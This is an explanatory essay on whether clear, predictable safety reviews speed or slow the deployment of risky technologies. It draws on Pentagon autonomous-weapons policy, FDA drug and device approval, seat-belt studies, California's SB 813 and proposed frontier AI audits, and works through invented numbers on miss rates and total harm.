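# When safety review procedures accelerate deployment instead of slowing it

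## What a safety review is and how it can speed deployment

A safety review checks a product's risks before it is developed, released or used. Drug regulators, aviation authorities, defence ministries and companies that build AI models all carry out such reviews. Some officials and scholars argue that a clear and predictable review can bring a risky technology into use sooner, because developers know what to do and users trust what has passed. Most people expect a review to slow the technology down, since the developer has to stop and wait for an answer.

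A US policy on autonomous weapons shows why someone might think safety review can speed deployment. The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action from an operator. In January 2023 it replaced its 2012 policy on these weapons with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, with new paragraphs on ethics, a full-page flowchart and a permanent working group. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association conceded, in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, that the additions might sound daunting. But he took them as "a green light to commanders and project managers", who could now see the steps ahead and the criteria they had to meet.

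The longer text kept the central requirement, a senior review in which top Pentagon officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. But the revision also exempted a few more kinds of weapon from this review, so the signal to go ahead may have come partly from less review and only partly from clearer review.

### Approval and the power to refuse

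Some reviewers have the power to refuse, which is the legal or practical ability to stop a deployment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has it by law. A company's safety team may have it in practice, if the chief executive always follows the team's advice. An outside laboratory that tests a product and publishes its findings does not have this power, although the publicity may have some effect.

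Under approval regulation, a developer must test a product and may not sell or use it until a regulator agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating AI this way, based on how aircraft and drugs are approved. An aircraft maker brings a design to the Federal Aviation Administration, and the two agree on ground and flight tests for prototypes. The maker may produce and sell the aircraft once the agency has verified the results. A drug company studies dosing and toxicity, runs several phases of clinical trials with thousands of patients, and then submits an application. An FDA team has 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve it.

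The Pentagon's senior review similarly requires a weapon to obtain approvals before it moves on. But the reviewers and the developers belong to the same department, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive all or part of a review "in cases of urgent military need".

A check can also test for the wrong things. In 1937 the control laboratory of a US drug company, S.E. Massengill, cleared a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep infections, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company shipped 633 crates. Nobody had tested the liquid for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze. More than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by passing a law that required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

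### The two errors of review

Massengill's laboratory passed a dangerous product, but a reviewer can also err by rejecting a safe one. Writers on drug regulation use statistical terms for these mistakes. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* defines a type I error as approving a drug that lacks true efficacy or safety, and a type II error as refusing a drug that is effective or safe. The victims of a wrongful approval are often easy to identify, but most patients who would have done better on a drug that was refused do not know it.

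Which of the two errors a regulator risks depends on when it decides. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation*, following the economist Charles Manski, describes a regulator with only preliminary data. If the regulator approves the drug now, it may turn out worse than the existing treatment. If the regulator waits for mature data, a better drug stays off the market in the meantime. On this view, a delay is a temporary rejection, and it does more harm the longer it lasts.

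Counting errors is harder than defining them. The most obvious measure is how many approved drugs a regulator later withdraws from the market, but a rise in withdrawals after a change of procedure is only a warning sign, not proof of more errors. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* reports an argument by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting that a withdrawal need not mean the reviewers erred. Drugs can have side effects that no approval process could have detected, and a regulator who then acts properly to find them has done the job.

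The miss rate is the share of dangerous products that a review lets through. Suppose developers submit 100 products, 10 of them dangerous, and reviewers catch 8 of the 10. The miss rate is 20 per cent, and 2 dangerous products reach users. Now suppose a clearer procedure attracts 300 products, 30 of them dangerous. If reviewers still miss 20 per cent, 6 dangerous products reach users, three times as many as before.

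Harm per deployment is the expected harm from one deployed product, and total harm is the sum of that harm across all deployed products. If a review halves harm per deployment but triples the number of deployments, total harm rises by 50%.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who praise predictable reviews may have any of three properties in mind:

- Clear criteria are published requirements from which a developer can learn what a product must show in order to pass.
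- Fixed timing is a set date or period within which the reviewer must decide or finish.
- The expected outcome is how sure a developer can be, before the review, that the product will pass.

Consider a hypothetical in which three towns license delivery drones. Ashby publishes its test, which requires a drone to land safely on 50 flights in a row after engineers cut one motor. The town has one examiner and no deadline for decisions. A drone maker can design for the test and rehearse it in its own yard, but cannot predict whether the licence will arrive this spring or next year.

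Brill has to answer every application within 90 days, so a drone maker can plan around that deadline. But Brill's only standard is that a drone be "acceptably safe", which gives the maker's engineers no specific requirement to design for.

Corley has no published test or deadline, but its examiners have passed all 40 drones that makers have submitted. A maker there will feel confident of passing without knowing what the examiners check or how long they will take. Corley's record is also hard to interpret, because the drones may have been good, makers may not have submitted weak ones, or the examiners' standards may be very low.

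A predictable review brings deployment forward only if enough developers expect to pass, because a developer who is certain of refusal will probably not build the product. Clear criteria can raise or lower that expectation. A drone maker that tests in the yard first will go to Ashby with confidence if its drone lands 50 times, and will not apply if the drone crashes on the ninth flight.

Research on medical products supports keeping these properties separate. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* cites Ariel Stern's distinction between two kinds of uncertainty in medical technology. Developers may not know how a novel device works in the body and how the regulator will understand it, or they may not know what an application should contain and in what format. Published guidance can settle the contents of an application fairly quickly, but learning how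 the device behaves requires studying it.

How quickly a review finishes is also a separate question from whether it ends in approval. Of the studies of FDA decisions covered in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, ten mainly measured the speed of review and five others looked at whether the agency approved the drug. The paper cautions that findings about speed do not necessarily apply to approval decisions.

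Even when a review procedure makes clear whom a developer must ask, its criteria can be unclear. The Pentagon's 2023 flowchart helps a project manager work out whether a weapon needs the senior review. But the policy also says that designs must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that has no agreed definition, so developers may have to guess how much human judgment is enough. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats in 2016 described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates.

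### Faster than what

Whether a safety review speeds up or slows down deployment depends on what would have happened otherwise, which could be no review, a vague review, or a ban.

Take an invented firm that needs 12 months to build a surgical robot.

| Regime | What happens | Month of first sale |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The firm sells as soon as it has built the robot | 12 |
| Clear review | The reviewer takes 4 months | 16 |
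| Vague review | The firm spends 5 months finding out what the reviewer wants, waits 4 months for an answer, and needs 3 more to redo a rejected application | 24 |
| Ban | The firm may not sell | None |

With the clear review, the firm can sell four months later than it could with no review and eight months earlier than with the vague one. Under the ban, it could not sell at all. Someone who wants to show that reviews speed deployment can therefore nearly always do so by comparing them with a ban, while a critic can compare them with no review to show the opposite. The useful evidence is about which alternative was realistic.

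A lack of rules can also cause delay. In *Stuck in translation*, a study of people who work in digital health, participants named both the lack of relevant regulation and the complexity of existing regulation as major obstacles. Those who dealt with drug and device companies described a "caution first" culture, which the companies had learned under strict approval rules and carried over into areas where the rules were unclear. The participants have a stake in the matter, and their accounts do not quantify the delay. But they suggest that without a clear review, a large, careful company may hesitate for a long time.

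A mistaken belief that something is banned can hold people back. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that many people in the department had believed such weapons were prohibited. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen describes a colonel working on requirements for counter-drone systems who had said publicly that policy required the military to keep a human in the decision cycle. No such rule existed, and Allen points out that the policy expressly exempted the kind of use in question from senior review. Learning the real procedure removes a barrier for such an officer, even if the procedure is slow.

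Deployment speed depends on when products reach users and how many ever do, so it can't be measured by the length of the review alone. The FDA's 6-to-10-month review starts only after all the clinical trials are finished. A shorter review doesn't get a drug to patients any sooner if the company spends the time saved on preparing its application.

### How a review could bring deployment forward

Those who expect a review to speed things up have several mechanisms in mind:

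- It ends uncertainty, so firms and investors stop holding back until they know what the rules will be.
- Staff who have a list of steps and a person to call can start work, where before they would have asked around or dropped the idea.
- Buyers and users who would hesitate over an untried product may accept one that has passed; Horowitz expects the senior review to have this effect on the troops who would use the weapons.
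- An official who has followed the procedure has some protection against blame if things go wrong, and so less reason to put off a decision.
- A deadline keeps the reviewer from sitting on an application.

These mechanisms depend on different features of a review. Clear steps and criteria can let staff start work even without a deadline, and a deadline can work even under a standard as loose as Brill's. Reassurance demands the most, because users have good reason to trust a pass only if reviewers would have failed a bad product. If reviewers pass everything, developers are certain of the outcome, but a pass gives users no information. Protection against blame demands the least, since it can speed up a decision even when the review catches nothing and makes deployment no safer.

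### Weapons, drugs and frontier AI

Three bodies of US evidence bear on these claims. One is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which can test whether a clearer procedure frees people who had faced a vague one or believed there was a ban, though it offers more testimony than dates. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered the department to update the policy again by early September 2026.

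Drug approval provides the best data. The FDA works to deadlines, and it approves some drugs early based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for the benefit patients care about. Researchers have approval dates and later safety records for many drugs, so they can study whether the deadlines sped up approvals and whether they let more dangerous drugs through.

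Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. Companies and government bodies test them for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, a process called pre-deployment evaluation. In 2024, when *Certified Safe* appeared, US developers ran these tests voluntarily. The AI cases can therefore show how a review affects release dates when the reviewer has little or no legal power to refuse approval, and whether today's tests are good enough for a regulator to base an approval on.

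## The view that clear reviews bring both speed and safety

The argument that a review can bring both speed and safety has four steps. First, unclear rules stop developers and officials from starting projects that could pass. Second, clear criteria remove this obstacle without lowering the standard. Third, users trust a product that has passed a real test. Fourth, people therefore adopt more of the technology, and what they adopt is safer. Each step has some supporting evidence but also faces a serious objection.

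### Unclear rules hold people back

Horowitz argues that myths about the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons have held the US military back. Some people wrongly believe that the policy bans these weapons, requires a human in the loop, or restricts research and prototypes. Officials who fear a bureaucratic fight may therefore avoid weapons that are already technically possible. He wants the Pentagon to clear up the myths so that it can adopt autonomy "with responsible speed".

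In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) similarly argues that the original 2012 directive left the scope and purpose of the senior review unclear, and that some leaders in the department took it as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems.

Medical devices provide better evidence that unclear rules delay approval. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data and found, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), that the first device of a new kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than the devices that followed it. Approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was, and they fell once the FDA published objective guidelines. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of a talk by Stern, later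 approvals for nine kinds of device took about 40% (6.1 months) less time after the FDA had explained what an application should contain and how it would be evaluated.

Small companies have less money to live on while they wait, and they seem to avoid going first. Smith School of Business reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among the pioneers than among the firms that followed them.

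Part of the gain from guidance may come from reviewers' experience. By the time the FDA can write guidance on a kind of device, its reviewers have usually handled a few, which might shorten later reviews even without published guidance. It is also hard to count the companies that never applied. Carpenter warns in *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium* that most claims that approval regulation makes firms avoid new products lack a sound comparison case. A firm that abandons a drug might have done so even without the regulation.

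Fear of review may also be only one of several obstacles. Horowitz himself thinks an autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test, because it could meet so many circumstances and targets, and clearer paperwork will not change that. In *Stuck in translation*, a project manager at a drug company blamed both the confusing rules and the firm's own compliance and legal staff, who had little experience of digital health. A clearer text may not even remove the fear. The Pentagon rewrote its policy in 2023, but Horowitz was still trying to dispel the same myths in 2025.

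Supporters can reply that their argument holds even if fear of the review is stopping only some projects, since a flowchart costs far less than a new weapon. That seems right, but it narrows the claim. Clear rules will help most where a product is nearly ready and doubt about the review is the last obstacle.

### Early answers under an unchanged standard

Horowitz argues that officials can remove the fear without making the review easier, so they can gain speed without giving up safety. He describes the senior review as a simple checklist that restates rules every weapon must already meet. For example, any weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail the legal review. Kahn likewise thinks the 2023 update mostly clarified the policy without changing its substance, and calls it an important step in balancing the speed of adoption with safety and ethics.

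A calculation with invented numbers shows how clarity alone could start a project. Suppose a system costs 10 to develop and pays 30 if the reviewer approves it, and the chance of approval is 30%. If the developer learns the answer only after spending the full 10, the expected value is

0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1

and nobody builds the system. Now suppose the reviewer publishes criteria that let the developer find out after spending 1. In 70% of cases the developer stops there and has lost only 1. In the other 30%, the developer spends the remaining 9 and collects 30. The expected value is

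0.3 × (30 − 9) − 1 = 5.3

and the project starts. The standard has not changed. Across 100 projects like this one, the late answer produces no systems at all and the early answer produces 30, each of which the old reviewer would also have approved.

The criteria do not have to be perfectly clear. Suppose that the developer's early reading of them is right only 70% of the time, both for systems that would pass and for systems that would fail. Of 100 projects, the developer then goes ahead with 21 of the 30 that would pass and, by mistake, with 21 of the 70 that would fail. The expected value of each project is

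0.21 × 30 − 0.42 × 9 − 1 = 1.52

which still makes it worth starting. The value reaches zero when the reading is right about 58% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss.

But a sudden increase in new projects is weak evidence that the standard has held, because either a clearer reviewer or a more lenient one could cause it. A developer who gets the answer late still breaks even when the chance of approval is one in three. A reviewer who became slightly more lenient, approving 35% of systems instead of 30%, would get the project started without publishing anything.

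Device makers' opinions are ambiguous in the same way. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes a survey of 204 manufacturers, partly funded by a trade association, in which 85% called the European authorities highly or mostly predictable and only 22% said the same of the FDA. But European reviewers certified only that a high-risk device was safe, while the FDA also wanted evidence that it was effective, as Grennan and Town explain in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020). The manufacturers may have found Europe more predictable because its criteria were clear, or just because they were confident of passing.

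Clear criteria also make it easier for developers to design to the test. In the calculation, the developers of the 70 failing systems give up, but in practice some would change their systems until they passed. This is welcome if the changes make the systems safer, but some changes will only improve performance on the test. If all 70 systems are dangerous and 20 pass because of such changes, the miss rate rises from zero to 29%, even though the published standard hasn't changed.

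One reply is to publish what a product must show while withholding some details of how reviewers will check it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of AI companies to be able to set their own metrics instead of just accepting the company's, and to protect their criteria against gaming. One of their models is penetration testing, in which hired experts search creatively for ways to break into a computer system, as an attacker would, going beyond a list of documented requirements. The drone examiners in Ashby could similarly announce that a drone must survive the loss of any one motor, without saying which motor they will cut.

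A developer's early reading of the criteria is less reliable when the reviewer withholds details. But in the calculation above, a developer who reads the criteria correctly 70% of the time still starts the project, so the reviewer can withhold quite a lot before the benefit of early information disappears.

### How a test creates confidence

Developers also need someone to use what they build. Suppose that half the surgical devices on the market are worth 100 to a hospital and half are worth 20, and the hospital cannot tell them apart. It will pay at most 60, the average. If a good device costs 70 to make, its makers will leave the market. Once the hospital realises that only bad devices remain, it will pay no more than 20. Economists call this adverse selection. If there were a test that only good devices passed, the hospital could pay up to 100 for a device that passed it, and the makers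 of good devices could return.

Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, has developed a theory of how drug regulation creates this kind of confidence. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) argues that approval regulation depends on combining required experiments with the power to refuse approval. Many governments make firms pay a fee or fill in a form before they sell a product, but users learn little from this about whether the product works.

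*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models this mathematically. A firm has a product of uncertain quality, x, which it can estimate better than the regulator can. The firm can run up to two experiments, each at a cost, and everyone sees whether they succeed. It then submits the product or withdraws it. If the regulator approves the product, the firm gains x and the regulator gains x − k, where k is the quality the regulator demands. The regulator therefore approves only products that it expects to reach k.

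In an example that fits the model, a strong product starts with an expected quality of 0.4, as if it had succeeded in 4 of 10 earlier trials, and a weak one starts with 0.3, as if it had succeeded in 3 of 10. The regulator requires 0.41 and cannot tell whether a product is strong or weak.

| Results of experiments | Strong product | Weak product |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4/10 = 0.40 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
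| One success | 5/11 = 0.45 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| One success, one failure | 5/12 = 0.42 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Two successes | 6/12 = 0.50 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

Neither product can pass untested. The regulator demands higher quality than the firm would settle for, so the firm runs more experiments than it would on its own. As a result, everyone is less uncertain about the products on the market.

In the model, users try one product at a time, learn from experience, and switch when another looks better. Carpenter and colleagues show that users who face less uncertainty switch sooner to products that really are better. This is true even if the review does not improve average quality, and even if users are not averse to risk. The earliest information has the largest effect, so a small reduction in uncertainty can raise use a lot.

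This theory supports clear criteria but not a predictable outcome. If the regulator approved every submission, firms with weak products would submit too. A record of one success and one failure is good enough for the strong product in the table but not for the weak one. The regulator's best policy in such cases is to approve some applications at random and refuse the rest, which discourages some firms with weak products from applying. The regulator will therefore approve some weak products and refuse some strong ones, and a firm that fully understands the standard may still not know whether it will pass.

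The model also assumes that users see the experiments' results and believe them. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the gain in confidence disappears if people think firms are fooling the regulator or colluding with it. They also leave out some costs of regulation, so the model cannot show that a review is worth having overall.

The idea can be tested with stents, the small tubes that doctors implant to hold open a narrowed heart artery. Grennan and Town tracked hospitals' use of each kind in the United States and the European Union from 2004 to 2013. Makers usually launched a stent in Europe first, and some stents then went through the larger trials that the FDA required while European doctors were already implanting them. European use of these stents rose over time and became less volatile. Neither happened with stents that were not in US trials, although doctors had been about equally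 uncertain about both groups at launch. Grennan and Town considered other explanations, such as the ordinary spread of a new product, and concluded that European doctors were most likely learning from the US trials. They also estimate that the European market for stents would shrink significantly if Europe required no testing.

The same trials that made doctors more willing to use a given stent also delayed US patients' access. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later than in Europe, and 81% of the products sold in Europe never reached the US market. US doctors had an average of 11 stents to choose from, compared with 39 for European doctors. Grennan and Town estimate that the information from the trials was worth the delay and the smaller choice, and that Europe would have gained from requiring trials at least 16 months longer than its own.

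### When trust goes beyond the test

Passing a review can also lead people to believe things that the reviewers never checked. CBS News' *Puzzling pills* reports a national survey of nearly 3,000 US adults, in which about 4 in 10 wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and one in four thought that it allows only drugs without serious side effects. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 breast cancer patients, few of whom knew that the FDA has different routes to approval. Some assumed that an approved drug must be better than the standard treatment.

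The patients whom Forrest and colleagues interviewed relied on their doctors to deal with uncertainty, so they might not need to understand approval if their doctors did. But in the national survey reported in *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, physicians in three specialties said they relied prominently on FDA approval when choosing a drug or device. They tended not to discuss with patients some of the main limitations of the evidence behind it. In *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, 83% of the 212 pharmacists who answered a question about approval standards wrongly thought that approval requires clinically significant results, statistically significant results or both. Fewer than 10% of the pharmacists invited took part, and those who didn't may know more or less than those who did.

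Excess trust in reviews is a problem for the view that clear reviews bring both speed and safety, because it speeds up adoption while reducing safety. People who think a pass proves more than it does will adopt a product faster than they should, and may take fewer precautions when they use it.

Supporters can point out that people often understand what approval mainly means. In the same survey of pharmacists, 91% knew that approval typically means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. Reviewers could also state how much assurance a pass provides. Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors promise much less. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, ranging from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to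 one, not yet feasible, where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Each audit would also list its assumptions and expire when they no longer held.

Labels like these would probably help, but the misunderstandings about drugs persist even though the FDA already requires drug labels to include information from trials.

### Audits as a route to AI adoption

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case that this view applies to AI. They propose audits in which outside experts, with deep access to confidential information, verify a frontier AI company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. Private auditors would do most of the auditing under government oversight. Brundage and colleagues expect these audits to make AI companies safer and their products more widely adopted.

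They cite a precedent in aviation. Leaders of the US aircraft industry championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification mandatory, because they believed aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential unless the federal government acted to improve safety.

Audits could increase the use of AI. A hospital or government agency that lacks the expertise to examine a model could rely on a shared audit, which would be cheaper than its own investigation. The audit would also give it some legal protection. Courts have not settled how much care an organisation must take when deploying frontier AI, so one that adopts a model today may later be found negligent. A credible audit would provide evidence, from before any harm occurred, that the decision to adopt the model was reasonable.

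Audits could also make AI easier to insure. Some insurers exclude harms from AI because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and hard to estimate. Audits could give them standardised data for pricing these risks, and they could then offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and require frontier AI companies that sell to them to have explicit cover. They also want governments to make audits a condition of procurement, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

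Procurement matters because a private auditor cannot block sales. In Carpenter's theory, firms run extra experiments because they cannot sell without them. An AI company can decline a voluntary audit and keep selling, and the companies that accept one bear a cost their rivals avoid. If large buyers and insurers rejected unaudited models, together they would have close to a regulator's power, at least over the customers that need insurance or sell to governments.

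The general idea also has support in industry. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes of the AI company Norm Ai argue that abuses and harms could weaken people's trust in AI and their acceptance of it. They want regulators to modernise and clarify old rules while keeping essential safeguards. Nay and Paredes have a stake in the matter, as do several contributors to the audit proposal, who work for organisations that test AI systems or develop insurance for them.

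The strongest objection is that AI has spread very quickly without such audits. Brundage and colleagues write that AI systems inform decisions affecting billions of people every day, and that auditing as they define it does not yet exist. Lack of trust has evidently not kept most people from using AI. Their argument is more convincing for high-stakes uses, where a mistake can do serious damage and the buyer has to answer for it. Even there, they give reasons to expect audits to increase adoption but do not measure how many hospitals or agencies are holding back because there are no audits.

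The case that outside testing can make a model safer is stronger. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United States and Britain have found problems in AI models that developers then addressed before release. But if audits also persuade many more organisations to use the models, total harm could still rise.

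## The view that clear reviews permit risks that should not be taken

Some critics agree that clear reviews speed deployment, and object to them for that reason. They believe that nobody should build certain products, and that officials with a procedure for approving them will eventually approve one. They also worry that total harm may not fall even if each product is safer.

### A procedure in place of a ban

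Arms-control campaigners make this argument about the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that it is "not a policy of self-restraint", because it helps the United States develop these weapons as long as developers follow existing law and ethical principles. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, agreed that the policy does not prohibit any particular weapon.

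Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that co-founded the campaign, reviewed the directive with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. They concluded that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons instead of controlling their development. They want states to ban both weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people. They would let militaries use other autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control.

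Under rules like these, an official would first ask whether a proposed weapon is banned, whereas under the Pentagon's policy the official asks which approvals it needs. Even if the weapon targets people, top officials can approve it or, in urgent cases, waive the review. The 2023 text also says that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be right if a weapon targets people or lacks meaningful human control.

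This objection would stand even if reviewers made no technical errors. If they passed only weapons that always hit the intended target, the campaigners would still want to ban those that target people. The miss rate therefore depends on who decides what counts as dangerous. A reviewer who looks only for malfunctions could report a miss rate of zero while passing every weapon the campaigners want to ban.

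Human Rights Watch also thinks the standard has weakened. The 2012 procedures were meant to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, whereas the 2023 text requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" of this, a phrase it uses six times. Human Rights Watch thinks the new wording suggests that a weapon counts as robust once its developers have done the tests. The new wording may just be more accurate, since no test can guarantee that a weapon will work. But a lenient reviewer could accept low confidence as sufficient without any change to the text.

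The critics have little direct evidence that the policy speeds development. Human Rights Watch says only that the more specific procedures "may" help to accelerate it, and cites an email from Klare, the expert who called the policy a green light. But supporters also expect the policy to speed development, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether that is good. The White House appears to think it is. Just Security reports that the 2026 order to update the directive was in a memorandum with instructions for the government to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and warfare.

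Supporters can answer that unlawful weapons would still fail the legal review. Critics therefore have to argue that some weapons are wrong to build even though existing law allows them. Many governments accept that argument. According to Human Rights Watch, more than 70 countries think a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions is necessary.

### Safer products and the same total harm

People who would not ban any product outright can still object that a clear review fails to reduce total harm. Suppose developers have 100 candidate systems, of which 20 are dangerous. Deploying a dangerous system causes an expected 100 units of harm, and deploying a safe one causes none.

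Under a vague review, most projects get stuck, and officials deploy 10 systems by waiver, 2 of them dangerous. The clear review that replaces it passes 72 of the 80 safe systems. The table shows the results if the clear review misses 10% or 25% of the dangerous systems.

| | Vague review | Clear review, 10% miss rate | Clear review, 25% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems deployed | 8 | 72 | 72 |
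| Dangerous systems deployed | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All systems deployed | 10 | 74 | 77 |
| Harm per deployment | 20 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Total harm | 200 | 200 | 500 |

At a miss rate of 10%, harm per deployment falls by 86%, but total harm does not change. The average falls only because 64 more safe systems are deployed. At a miss rate of 25%, total harm is two and a half times as high as under the vague review, although harm per deployment is still only a third of what it was. In both cases, an agency that reported only the average could truthfully say that safety had improved.

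The vague review keeps total harm low because it stops nearly everything, including 18 of the 20 dangerous systems and 72 of the 80 safe ones. A clear review lets most of the safe systems through and must catch at least 18 of the 20 dangerous ones on their merits to avoid raising total harm. If developers respond to the clear review by submitting twice as many systems, with the same share of dangerous ones, it must catch at least 38 of the 40 dangerous ones, a miss rate of no more than 5%.

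This does not show that real reviews increase total harm. To check, someone would have to know how many dangerous products developers submitted, how many the reviewers missed, and how many would have reached users anyway.

Legal scholars make a related distinction between how much people do something and how carefully they do it. In driving, for example, the activity level is the number of miles driven and the care level is how cautiously a person drives each mile (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). In the table, only the number and mix of systems change, but critics argue that approval may also make people less careful.

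### Whether safety measures make people careless

The best-known evidence for this concerns cars. From the late 1960s, US rules required all new vehicles to have seat belts and other safety devices. Peltzman (1975) argued that drivers who were less likely to be hurt in a crash would drive more recklessly, and found evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking since the rules began.

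Peltzman later told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that the finding came about when a research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and could not find any benefit. When they held other factors constant, the rules appeared to have caused more accidents. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises the claim as being that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. If that was right, the rules had moved some of the danger from drivers to pedestrians and cyclists, who had no say in how fast anyone drove.

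Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect or none:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the direct protection from the devices seemed to swamp it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting, along with an important reduction in deaths.
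- Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on seat belt use from every US jurisdiction. They found that belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the official estimate, and found no significant support for the idea that wearing a belt makes people drive less carefully.

Studies of other groups give mixed results. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers are paid to use any added safety to go faster, so they are probably an extreme case. Among the cycling studies reviewed in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, one found that helmets had no effect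 on speed, and another found that only men rode faster with a helmet.

These studies suggest that people sometimes offset part of a safety gain by taking more risks, but ordinary drivers seldom offset all of it. The effect of a safety review could be larger or smaller. Drivers know when they are wearing a seat belt and have a fair idea of what it does, while people who use an approved product have to guess what the reviewers tested. The surveys of patients and pharmacists described earlier show that many guess wrong.

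In the example with a 10% miss rate, suppose the people using the 72 safe systems become careless enough to cause 1 unit of harm with each. Total harm rises from 200 to 272, although the reviewers make no more mistakes than before.

### Approval as protection from lawsuits

Approval can also weaken a maker's reasons to be careful if it protects the maker from lawsuits. Two US Supreme Court cases show that whether approval gives this protection depends on the law.

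*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was using it to open a patient's blocked artery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its strictest process for high-risk devices. The Supreme Court ruled that a 1976 federal law prevented the patient from suing under state law over the device's design and labelling, because a win would in effect impose safety requirements beyond the FDA's. Patients can still sue if a maker breaks the FDA's own requirements and state law provides a matching claim.

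In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug whose label the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court let her keep the damages a jury had awarded because Congress had not barred such lawsuits over prescription drugs, and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

The difference matters most when a maker learns of a danger after approval. A drug company that stays silent about the danger risks having to pay the people it harms. A maker of a high-risk device has less to fear from such claims as long as it meets the FDA's requirements, though the FDA can still take action against it. The rulings show that lawmakers can require approval without giving makers legal protection, but they are not evidence of whether device makers became less careful.

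California lawmakers faced this choice with SB 813. Under the March 2025 version of the bill, the state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer or a company that deployed it could have used the certificate as a defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

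The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, calls this near-total immunity. It describes a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts it on the streets anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because their findings might later help prove intent. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards.

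Supporters of the bill, including a group of academics and civil society experts, hoped trust and legal clarity would lead to widespread adoption of AI. The committee agreed that independent checks were a good aim, but suggested that the trust a certificate earned might be enough reward. The bill's author then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. An injured person could rebut this presumption with evidence.

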